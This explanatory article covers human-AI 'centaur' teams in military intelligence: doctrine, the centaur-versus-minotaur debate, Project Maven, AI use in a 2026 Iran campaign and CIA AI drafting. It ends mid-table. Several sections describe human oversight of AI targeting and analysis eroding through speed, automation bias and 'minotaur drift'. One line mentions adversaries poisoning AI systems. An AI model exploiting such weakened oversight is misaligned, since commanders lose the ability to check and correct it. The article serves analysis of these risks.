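# Human-machine "centaur" teams in military intelligence: what they are, how they would be organised and how they can be tested

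## What is a centaur team in military intelligence?

A centaur team in military intelligence is one or more analysts working with AI on a shared task, such as judging what an opposing force will do next. The analysts direct the work and make the final judgement. The name comes from the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The military adopted the term from chess, where players began competing with computer assistance in the late 1990s. Around 2015, US defence writers began using it for almost any pairing of soldiers and intelligent machines. In response, critics have used "minotaur", after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body, for teams in which the machine directs and people carry out its instructions.

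Most of that debate concerns weapons and robots. Intelligence work differs from both because it produces judgements, usually written, about hidden things, and months may pass before anyone learns whether a judgement was right.

### One question through the intelligence cycle

Suppose a corps commander asks whether an armoured brigade across a river will attack within three days. Armed forces call the process for answering such a question the intelligence cycle: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. (NATO doctrine includes analysis in processing and US doctrine adds a feedback step, but the order is much the same.) The all-source analyst is central to this process and combines every kind of report, from images and intercepts to human sources and public material.

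During direction, the analyst helps to break the commander's question into smaller ones that could be answered using a sensor or a source. For example, an attack across a river needs bridging equipment, fuel and ammunition close to the bank, and field hospitals. Each of these is an indicator, so the staff asks for it to be looked for. Satellites, drones, intercept units and the handlers of human sources then gather the material. The analyst rarely collects anything, but monitors what arrives and what is missing, and asks for a second pass if, for instance, cloud hid a fuel depot.

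Processing makes the raw material usable. An imagery specialist marks the vehicles in a photograph and a linguist translates an intercept. Under NATO practice, reports from human sources are also graded from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. In the analysis step, the all-source analyst tests rival explanations against all of this evidence: the brigade may be preparing an attack, holding an exercise, or staging a feint to pin the corps in place. Two reports that agree may come from a single source, and the absence of bridging equipment may mean either that no attack is coming or that the camouflage is good. Dissemination delivers the result to the commander, as a paper or a briefing, early enough to be useful, and the commander usually has another question at once.

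In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015, sets the rules for that product. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and judgement, and weigh alternatives. Intelligence professionals call these standards analytic tradecraft. The directive also ties words of probability to numbers in seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent), with "likely" at 55 to 80 and "very likely" at 80 to 95. NATO's scale has five bands, and its "likely" covers 60 to 90 percent. An attack with a probability of 85 percent is therefore "very likely" in an American paper but "likely" in a NATO one, which can easily lead to mistakes by allied staff and by any software that drafts in both styles.

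Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability of an event. Confidence describes how well supported the estimate is: how many independent sources there are, how good they are, and how much of the reasoning rests on assumption. Suppose two analysts both give the attack an even chance. The first has watched the brigade closely for a week and has good evidence that the enemy general has yet to decide. The second has one intercept, and cloud has hidden the brigade for four days. The commander gains little by waiting for more collection in the first case, but in the second a single drone flight might move the estimate to 20 percent or to 80. Directive 203 therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, since a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" will tend to combine the two into a stronger claim than the analyst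 meant.

AI can be used at any step of this work. Image-recognition systems find and label objects in satellite or drone pictures, usually with a score for each label. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can search, translate, summarise and draft. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using databases and other software. An agent might pull every report on the brigade since Monday, compare them with the list of indicators and draft a request for new imagery. None of these outputs is yet an analytic judgement in the sense of Directive 203. A score of 0.9 for the label "bridge-layer" reflects how well part of the image fits that category. It is not the probability that the brigade will cross the river, or the analyst's confidence in that probability. Unless someone has checked the scores against known cases, it may not even be the probability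 that the vehicle is a bridge-layer.

### From Advanced Chess to the Pentagon

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, he played a match in León, Spain, in which each player had help from a PC running the chess software of his choice (Kasparov, 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*). He called this format Advanced Chess and hoped that people and machines together would play better chess than anyone had seen.

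Military writers remember the result of a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, which the website Playchess.com opened to any mixture of people and computers. The prize money drew several groups of strong grandmasters, each working with several machines, but two amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credited the pair's skill at coaching their programs to look deeply into positions, which he said outweighed the grandmasters' understanding and other entrants' more powerful computers. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

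Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) call this Kasparov's Law in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, although it is inferred from only one tournament. Nobody tested the same amateurs with a worse method, or the grandmasters with the amateurs' method, so we can only guess how much the process contributed compared with luck or a better knowledge of the programs. Phillips-Levine and colleagues also point out that the winners were "weak" only at chess, and knew very well what their software could and could not do.

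In their intelligence example, an AI system scans hundreds of refinery maintenance notices and thousands of cargo manifests, finds planned shutdowns and delayed tankers, and reports that a hostile state is preparing economic blackmail. To weigh that warning, an analyst must know which delays the system counted, how unusual they are, and whether politics or the environment might explain them. A "better process" here therefore means a way to trace the machine's conclusion back to its evidence. The amateur chess players also had two advantages that the analyst lacks. Both players in a chess game can see the whole position, and a bad move usually becomes apparent before the game ends.

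The idea entered defence policy through Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, and his Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a way to deter a great power without matching its forces in number. The first offset relied on tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. The third would rely on people working with intelligent machines. Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015) reports that Work used freestyle chess in September 2015 to calm fears of killer robots. The U.S. Department of Defense's transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), records him telling the 2005 story again at a California conference that November and listing five building blocks: learning machines for threats too fast for people, human-machine collaboration in decisions, wearable and other aids for soldiers,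 crewed and uncrewed systems fighting together, and autonomous weapons.

Intelligence falls under the block on collaboration in decisions. Robert Work wanted machines to help people decide better and faster, but to stop short of full automation because algorithms draw on old data, while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. His best-known example was the F-35 fighter, which he described as a flying sensor that sorts data for its pilot. Another example, much closer to an analyst's work, was software that would go through some 90,000 social media posts a day connected with the Islamic State and display the patterns to a decision-maker, who could change the display to suit his or her way of thinking.

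The word "centaur" came largely from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Work had once led. In March 2015, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) presented centaur chess as a model for armies. Within days of Work's speech that November, CNAS (2015) was calling his programme "centaur warfighting", and Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) brought the term to more readers. Its meaning soon broadened, and *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) described robots paired with crewed vehicles, decision aids and assisted operations all as forms of centaur.

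### Scharre's case for the centaur

Scharre made the full argument in 2016, in a law-journal article called "Centaur Warfighting" and in a chapter of the same name in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He argues that every complex system fails sometimes, and that automation is fast, precise and reliable under the conditions its designers foresaw but brittle outside them. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be false. An autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". People are slower and make more routine mistakes, but they can adapt and can disregard an order that makes no sense.

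Scharre therefore considers the choice between people and machines a false one, and cites chess as proof that the two can be combined. In centaur chess, the program catches blunders, while the player sets the strategy, directs the search towards promising lines and decides what to play when several programs recommend different moves.

A person who fires a weapon may have up to three roles: an essential operator, without whom the weapon would miss; a moral agent, who judges whether the target is worth the harm; and a fail-safe, who stops the attack when something has gone wrong. One crew filled all three roles in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. Two American F-15E jets set out to attack a Serbian radar with a bomb that a crew member steers using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the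 officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

Scharre argues that machines can do the essential operator's work, often better than people, but that the moral and fail-safe roles are far harder to automate. He therefore favours designs that automate the first role and keep people in the other two. His model is C-RAM, a US system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its radars track the incoming rounds and its software blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but an operator must check each target before the gun can shoot. This check separates each engagement from the next and keeps one error from turning into many, much as a circuit breaker does on a stock exchange.

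Scharre attaches two conditions. The first is that operators need training and a culture that require them to use their own judgement; otherwise they are in the loop in name only. He blames misplaced trust in automation for the friendly aircraft that US Patriot missile batteries shot down in the Iraq war. The second is that operators need time. A chess player with 30 to 60 seconds a move adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. Scharre expected players to need more time as computers improved, until they added nothing however long they had. The second condition is the bigger problem for his case, because it implies that chess will eventually stop supporting it.

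In intelligence, the essential operator's part corresponds to sifting, translating and writing first drafts, and the fail-safe is the analyst who stops a bad report before it reaches the commander. Petrov, whose task was to judge a warning, was doing something close to intelligence analysis. But a fail-safe needs some information from outside the system being supervised. The F-15E officer had it because he could see the steeple. An analyst who reads the forty reports that software picked out of ten thousand may have no comparable source, and can hardly object to the omission of a report they never saw.

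### The minotaur and the replies to it

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke accept that people and machines will fight in teams, but dispute that people will lead them. Their first premise is that computers are better at planning, calculating and sorting data than robots are at crossing mud or loading a gun. A team that divides work by ability would therefore give the thinking to machines and the physical work to people. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Algorithms determine what to ship and where it is, and workers fetch it by following instructions on a handheld device. The military equivalent is identifying and ranking targets using combined data from drones, satellites, cameras and intercepts, a task that can exceed human ability.

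On their second premise, authority can shift to the machine without anyone deciding that it should. People tend to over-trust a system that has proved generally reliable, which psychologists call automation bias. A system that draws on many sensors also has a better view than the soldier it advises, so overriding it may be unwise as well as rare. In time, soldiers come to treat its advice as an order. Faster combat also shifts authority to the machine, because an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that does not. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that even C-RAM, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur, since its operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. That disagreement depends on how often operators refuse a target and how often they are right to, both of which can be counted.

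This argument applies more strongly to intelligence analysis than to infantry combat. Infantry teams still need human soldiers because robots are clumsy, but an analyst's work is almost entirely mental. People must still recruit and meet human sources. Apart from that, it is easy to picture an intelligence minotaur, in which software sets the collection plan and prioritises the queue while analysts label images, clear items and sign off.

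Sparrow and Henschke see possible benefits in minotaurs, which might prevent friendly fire, spare soldiers' lives and win just wars. The Kantian worry is that a machine that sends people to their deaths treats them as mere means, though Sparrow and Henschke admit that human commanders also sacrifice lives. They also concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that whether a team counts as one or the other depends on where one draws its boundary. An AI squad leader, for example, might serve under a human officer. Similarly, an intelligence cell whose software assigns every task looks like a minotaur to the analyst but like a centaur to the director who chose the software and set the question.

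Scharre and Sparrow debated this question in the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023). Scharre conceded that chess engines are now so strong that a person only gets in the way, and said that Kasparov now compares the human role to that of a shepherd, who picks the right system for each job. But he argued that societies decide how to use a technology, and that some tasks may belong to people even where machines could do them, because decisions about force are the core of the military profession. Sparrow answered that competition narrows the choice. If an adversary hands command to machines and starts to win, moral objections will be hard to sustain, and generals who have stopped exercising command may be unable to take it back. Scharre's reply shows that a military could keep its centaurs, but gives less reason to think that it would do so under pressure.

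Two proposals from the US Army War College would choose between centaurs and minotaurs by level of command. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, expect minotaurs at the tactical and operational levels, where speed wins fights, and accept that they may be appropriate there. At the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to start a war and on what terms to end it, they want a "strategic centaur": senior officers who train with AI and think faster because of it, but still make the decisions themselves. As a warning, they cite Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. By their account, analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each target package and often checked only that the target was a man.

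That case fits poorly with their own scheme. The reviews took place well below the strategic level, but the harm that worries Barry and his co-authors, a war that is harder to end, is strategic. The same problem arises throughout intelligence, because lower levels pass their assessments upwards. A leader who keeps the final say still reasons from what lower headquarters send, and if software has chosen the evidence there, the leader's decision comes too late to recover what the software left out.

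A later article by Barry and Wilcox for the Modern War Institute is stricter. They describe a "minotaur drift", in which a tool meant to support thinking begins to direct it, especially when headquarters staff are tired or short-handed. A division operations officer told them that in a crisis it is easier "to edit than create". They argue that commanders should prevent the drift at the strategic level and allow it at lower levels only by deliberate choice. Their "neocentaur" would pair people at every level with hybrid AI, which combines generative models with symbolic ones that follow explicit rules, so that the same question gets the same answer each time. They see the greatest danger at the operational level, in division headquarters during a crisis and corps headquarters during a large war. Intelligence staffs there might use these deterministic tools for target and terrain analysis within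 a planning cycle of 24 to 48 hours, while planners may do better without purely generative tools that propose courses of action.

Barry and Wilcox's diagnosis is more persuasive than their remedy. They refer to trials in classrooms and wargames but give no scores. A deterministic system is easier to audit, but it can be wrong in the same way every time. They also argue that generative AI suppresses novelty and cannot exercise the judgement that command requires. Machine learning as a whole is not so limited. In the U.S. Army War College debate, Scharre had pointed to opening moves in chess and Go that AI systems discovered and that experts did not at first understand. Game-playing systems differ from language models, so the example does not refute Barry and Wilcox, but it does suggest that basing a doctrine on what is "uniquely human" is risky.

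### Tool, supervised agent or teammate

The general military term for all these arrangements is "human-machine teaming", but authors define it differently. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) uses "teaming" mainly for tasks in physical space and calls shared cognitive work, such as decision-making, "human-machine collaboration". The Atlantic Council (2023) uses "teaming" for both, including work with AI agents that have no physical form. An analyst and a language model are therefore a team only in the Atlantic Council's usage.

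The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written by an expert committee for the US military, defines a human-AI team as at least one person and one AI system that must coordinate to finish a task. The members depend on one another, and each acts with some independence. A soldier using a map is not a team in this sense, because the map does not respond to the soldier. Kaushal and colleagues distinguish a team from a person with equipment by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. Gunners and their artillery have no such loop, because the gunners know what the gun will do and it produces no information of its own that they must take into account.

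By this standard, an analyst who runs an object detector over a photograph is using a tool. An AI agent that plans its own searches for reports on the brigade is more than a tool, and the analyst directs it through what engineers have long called supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal, monitors progress, and steps in when the results look wrong. A teammate would also adapt to the analyst. It might notice that the analyst had overlooked an intercept, or ask what the commander intended to do with the answer. The National Academies committee judged that the AI systems of its day fell well short of being teammates, but still thought the goal worth pursuing.

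The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate". He argues that designers cannot build machines that live up to it, and that a term such as "supertool" makes it clearer that the machine serves a person's goals. The National Academies committee replied that soldiers have long worked in teams with dogs, and that members of a team need not have equal authority. The choice of word matters in practice because an analyst who thinks of a language model as a colleague may treat its agreement as a second opinion, even though its output is based on the same reports and adds no independent evidence.

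In a "centaur" team, the person directs the machine, which can be a tool, an agent or a teammate. Having the person in charge does not guarantee that the pair will outperform either member alone, although the term's use in chess suggests that it will. The National Academies committee thought a human-AI team would outperform its members only if the people could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. On control, the committee cites a NATO working group, which listed freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

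For the brigade on the river, those conditions mean that the analyst can change the question and the list of indicators, as well as work with those the software proposes. The analyst can also open reports that the software ranked low, and has time to read some of them. They have the authority to reject the software's draft, and sometimes do. They choose the words "likely" and "low confidence" in the final paper based on their own reading of the evidence, and can defend them when the commander asks why. An analyst with twenty seconds for each item in a queue meets none of these conditions, even if the organisation chart shows a human at the top.

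## Which intelligence tasks are shared with AI today?

AI now does much of the work in the middle of the intelligence cycle, turning raw images, recordings and text into material analysts can use. It does less at either end, where people decide what to look for and what the evidence means, but its share there is growing quickly. In March 2024, Brown's *The Incalculable Element* described US agencies as relying on simple machine learning and computer vision to sort data from technical sensors. That September, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that works on AI and national security, reported in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* that managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Since then, the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report, and the Pentagon has launched software agents that scan its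 intelligence feeds continuously.

### From collection to dissemination

People still make most of the decisions about direction and collection. *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), testimony to Congress by the deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), describes officers and their military partners sitting side by side to balance requests for satellite images against national priorities. NGA, which analyses imagery for the US government, is also helping military commands to use AI in collection. An algorithm can work out when a satellite will next pass over the armoured brigade on the river. But if that pass is used to observe the brigade, another commander can't use it, so somebody with authority has to decide whose question matters more.

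Processing is different because people cannot keep up with the volume of data. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). NGA's director, Bredenkamp, expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If software did not check these images first, most would not be examined at all. Markham told Congress that tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns already do about 30 percent of "basic analytic work", although he did not define the term. Soldiers in Arizona are testing software that processes hours of drone video in minutes, according to *The Army's New Intel Playbook*. The Decoder's *CIA plans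 to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists translation among the CIA's recent AI projects.

In processing, the analyst checks the labels. Suppose a detector searches 10,000 images, of which 100 show a bridge-layer. If it finds 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, it raises 288 alerts, of which 198 are false. An analyst can check 288 images in a few hours. The ten missed bridge-layers are a bigger problem, because they are among the 9,712 rejected images that nobody plans to open. Someone has to check a sample of those images to estimate how many bridge-layers the detector misses.

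In the analysis step, AI mostly searches, sorts and drafts. In SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of a conference in April 2026, two recently retired CIA executives explain how software triages reports and searches them by meaning. One of them, Wayne McCool, wanted analysts to experiment widely but to keep unrefined output away from policymakers. Prediction is less common, though the US military tried it in Afghanistan. *Raven Sentry* describes the algorithm it used, which could predict where attacks would happen. Such forecasts suit a machine better than most judgements do, because analysts soon learn whether an attack took place and can score the result. For the harder estimates, the analyst decides the final wording, partly because the commander will want to question someone about it.

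Dissemination was the first step at which a US agency openly removed people from some products. In June 2025, NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency was circulating products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), some of which no person had touched. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label distinguishes products whose images a machine interpreted from those it only distributed. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know the difference so they could ask further questions. He also said a person may still need to check output used for targeting, warning or the safety of navigation.

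### Project Maven

Project Maven is the longest-running public example of this division of labour. In 2017, Robert Work, who had promoted the centaur idea, set up a team under Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, to bring machine learning into military operations. Its first product labelled objects in video from small ScanEagle drones and reached the Middle East that December. After a week of combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

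Cukor wanted to do more than label video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how he and the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to link intelligence analysts directly with the units that fire. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and attended the exercises, where soldiers showed them what had failed. The result was the Maven Smart System, a platform on which analysts, commanders and firing units share one map. In 2022, the Pentagon transferred the imagery models, now called NGA Maven, to NGA, and the platform's licences and text functions to its own Chief Digital and AI Office. In a March 2026 memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the platform a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026)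 reported that every combatant command was using the platform by then.

The version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took in 179 sources of data in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data can include drone video, radar, intercepts and documents. Cukor estimated that before Maven, people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

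CSIS describes the next steps, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. Computer-vision models find a possible target and draw a yellow box around it on the user's screen. A person reviews the label and selects the target. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A person picks one, orders the attack and then watches the effects through the same sensors. People therefore act at a minimum of three points, but each time they are responding to what the software shows them.

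Large language models have extended Maven from recognising objects to interpreting them. Users can question the system in ordinary language or upload documents for it to analyse. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. CSIS had to base its account of this part of the system on interviews, company papers and demonstrations, including a 2023 demonstration of planned features. It is therefore less clear how analysts use it day to day.

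These functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Replacing the model affects analysts as well as engineers, because what analysts have learned about Claude's typical mistakes may not apply to its successor.

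#### How accurate is it, and how many people does it save?

The best-known accuracy figures come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024, which the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* summarises. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The 80 percent figure from 2017 covered easier categories in a single kind of video, so the lower figures do not mean that the software had become worse. Soldiers also told Probasco that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and that they had worked with its developers to improve it.

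Nearly three years later, these numbers are mainly useful as evidence that conditions affect performance. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now lists among Maven's successes models accurate enough to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that the agency has also begun to accredit imagery models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. The 2024 comparison also gives no score for a soldier using the software, the centaur arrangement the military intends to use, because it only compares soldiers with software.

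Probasco wrote in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. But the corps was running exercises against practice targets, not fighting a war. At least 21 companies also helped build and adjust the system, and their staff are not included in the 20. The reduction in staff is probably large, but the comparison does not show a hundredfold gain in each analyst's productivity.

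Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be long enough to confirm that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but not to find out whether the report that placed it there came from a reliable source, unless someone had already checked.

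### Speed in the 2026 Iran war

The most widely quoted figures on AI in intelligence come from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, and nearly all of them measure speed or volume. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites press reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, and a Central Command fact sheet that puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS credits the Maven system with helping to strike the first 1,000 and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven existed.

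It is hard to say how much of that increase came from AI, because a military that chooses when to start a war can prepare its first day's targets months ahead and have its aircraft and missiles ready. The average fell to about 325 targets a day over the following 37 days. The number of targets struck also does not show how many were correctly identified, and one strike hit a school in Minab.

Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed NGA official quoted in her book also put the gain from language models at five times, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. An analyst would treat these as one source, because both reached the public through Manson. At 5,000 a day, Maven would process a target about every 17 seconds. Manson adds that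 commanders still make the final decision, but that the process leading up to it moves so fast that they are losing the ability to verify it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, made a more specific claim in Senate testimony in May. He said that on the first day of the war, a small team used AI to speed up threat warnings to Reaper drones and other aircraft. The information was originally Top Secret national intelligence, and people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the new tools convert it to the lower Secret level and deliver it in two or three seconds. Conley described the people as "on the loop", meaning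 that they supervise the flow instead of handling every message.

Conley also said that his command had data showing the tool "saved a lot of aircraft", but he did not say how many. Reports put American losses at some 24 Reapers and two crewed aircraft shot down by hostile fire, and it is unknown how many would have been lost without the warnings. Still, this is the most persuasive of the wartime claims, because it concerns one defined task and the benefit of speed is obvious. With a warning in three seconds rather than 20 minutes, a crew can avoid a missile battery that it might otherwise have flown over. The risks are also fairly specific: the software might remove a detail that the pilot needs, or leave in one that exposes a source.

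### Agents and chatbots at the Pentagon

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which moves AI closer to the commander's decision. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". (DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a smaller company. The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners.

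The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concern about how powerful such agents are and who governs them. The department's assurance covers only the last step, the commander's decision. Intelligence officers used to decide which developments were worth reporting, and an analyst who sees the options at the same time as the commander has little chance to object. The announcement does not specify whether the agents' findings go through an analyst first.

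The War Department opened GenAI.mil, a more ordinary tool, in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, expect ChatGPT Mil to help mainly with planning and logistics work that involves many documents. They argue that AI is changing headquarters well before anyone fires a weapon, for instance in the running estimates that each staff section keeps for its commander. An intelligence section's estimate is its current view of what the enemy has and what it may do.

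### The CIA's report and its AI "coworkers"

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public account of the agency's plans in a speech at the SCSP summit on April 9, 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

Accounts of that report differ on how much people contributed. Defense One, whose reporter covered the speech, writes only that AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while SCSP, which hosted the event, calls it "AI-assisted". The agency has not published the report or disclosed its subject. These descriptions could fit either a compilation of foreign press coverage or an assessment of a foreign leader's plans,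 so the episode is weak evidence about what AI can do in analysis.

Ellis said the CIA will build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported. They will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is easier to believe of editing than of drafting key judgements, in which analysts state what they believe and how likely it is. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may change the wording without considering a different answer.

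The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* discusses Ellis's remarks that analysts at the agency are already working out how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces. Under Directive 203, a paper that relies on a model's summary of twelve reports still needs to cite all twelve reports.

The CIA's leadership wants to adopt new technology quickly. In mid-2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, announced a reorganisation that created a Directorate of Mission Systems for cybersecurity and data infrastructure. The reorganisation also aims to speed up the purchase of commercial technology (SC Media, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, 2026). Ratcliffe has argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

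### Other countries

Israel has used AI to recommend targets for years. Its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender has scored people in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes the usual description of Lavender and has called it a database that helps analysts cross-check sources. Even so, a database that ranks people also influences which of them analysts examine.

Both American and Ukrainian systems have been tested in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, called the war "our laboratory" in an interview cited by the Kyiv Independent. Maven's results there were mixed. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its own Avengers software was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras. As in Maven's early work, people interpret what the software detects.

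Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. Richard Moore, who led the service until 2025, told the SCSP summit that AI shortens the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it. In China, researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army published a paper in 2024 on ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Meta's open Llama model to gather and process intelligence. The paper shows interest in the same tasks, but it does not prove that any Chinese unit uses the tool.

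American systems are also spreading to allies. NATO allies use the Maven Smart System, and Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthi movement in Yemen. The command has also announced a military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. An ally that receives a target from such a system may know even less than the American analyst about how the software found it.

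### What should decide the split?

An analyst could divide the commander's question about the brigade into how many vehicles are at its base and why they are there. Current systems can attempt both parts. Whether the analyst should hand either over depends first on how quickly someone can check the answer. A count is quick to check, because the software can draw a box around each vehicle on the photograph and the analyst can see in a minute whether a box surrounds a tank or a shed. CSIS describes such counting as largely automated. Checking an explanation takes almost as long as doing the analysis, because the analyst has to reread the reports, look for others that the software left out and test rival explanations. A hurried analyst will probably skip that check.

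How much harm an error does depends on what the commander will do with the answer. A count that is wrong by three vehicles hardly matters in a monthly summary, but it matters a great deal if one of the three is a bus and the list goes to an artillery unit. In all three of Whitworth's exceptions, a mistake can kill people. Delay can also do harm. Conley's threat warnings are as serious as anything on Whitworth's list, but it made sense to let machines pass them on because a late warning was worse than an occasional false one. With the brigade, the analyst has three days, so a person has time to examine why it is there.

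An opponent may also have planted the evidence. If some of the tanks in a photograph are inflatable, an accurate count of the photograph will overstate the number at the base. A second sensor can help, since a decoy may not give off the heat of a running engine or leave the tracks of a 40-tonne vehicle. Deception about purpose is harder to catch. If the brigade is staging a feint, its commander wants the fuel trucks and field hospitals to be visible, and software that matches reports against a list of indicators will find what the enemy has arranged. Speakers at the SCSP summit also worried that people would trust an AI's confident output when an adversary had poisoned it. The analyst should therefore ask which preparations the enemy could have hidden but chose not to, and should keep some sources that the same software has not processed.

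Finally, explaining why the vehicles are there, unlike counting them, partly means judging the enemy's intentions. Language models can write plausible accounts of an enemy's motives, and Batir's description of Maven suggests that analysts already ask for them. It is hard to know how good those accounts are. Developers can test a vehicle detector on thousands of labelled photographs, but there are few comparable cases of generals massing troops beside a river, and the generals' true plans often stay secret for years. For this half of the question, the analyst can ask the machine to propose explanations and search for evidence against each one, then make their own estimate of the probability and record which reports would change it.

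## How would a team be organised?

Someone has to give the machine its tasks, check its output and release the report, however the team divides the work on the brigade question. In a conventional intelligence section, a senior analyst assigns the question, colleagues review the draft and a supervisor approves it. The main designs for centaur teams distribute these jobs differently.

| Design | Who gives the tasks | Who checks | Who releases |
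|---|---|---|---|
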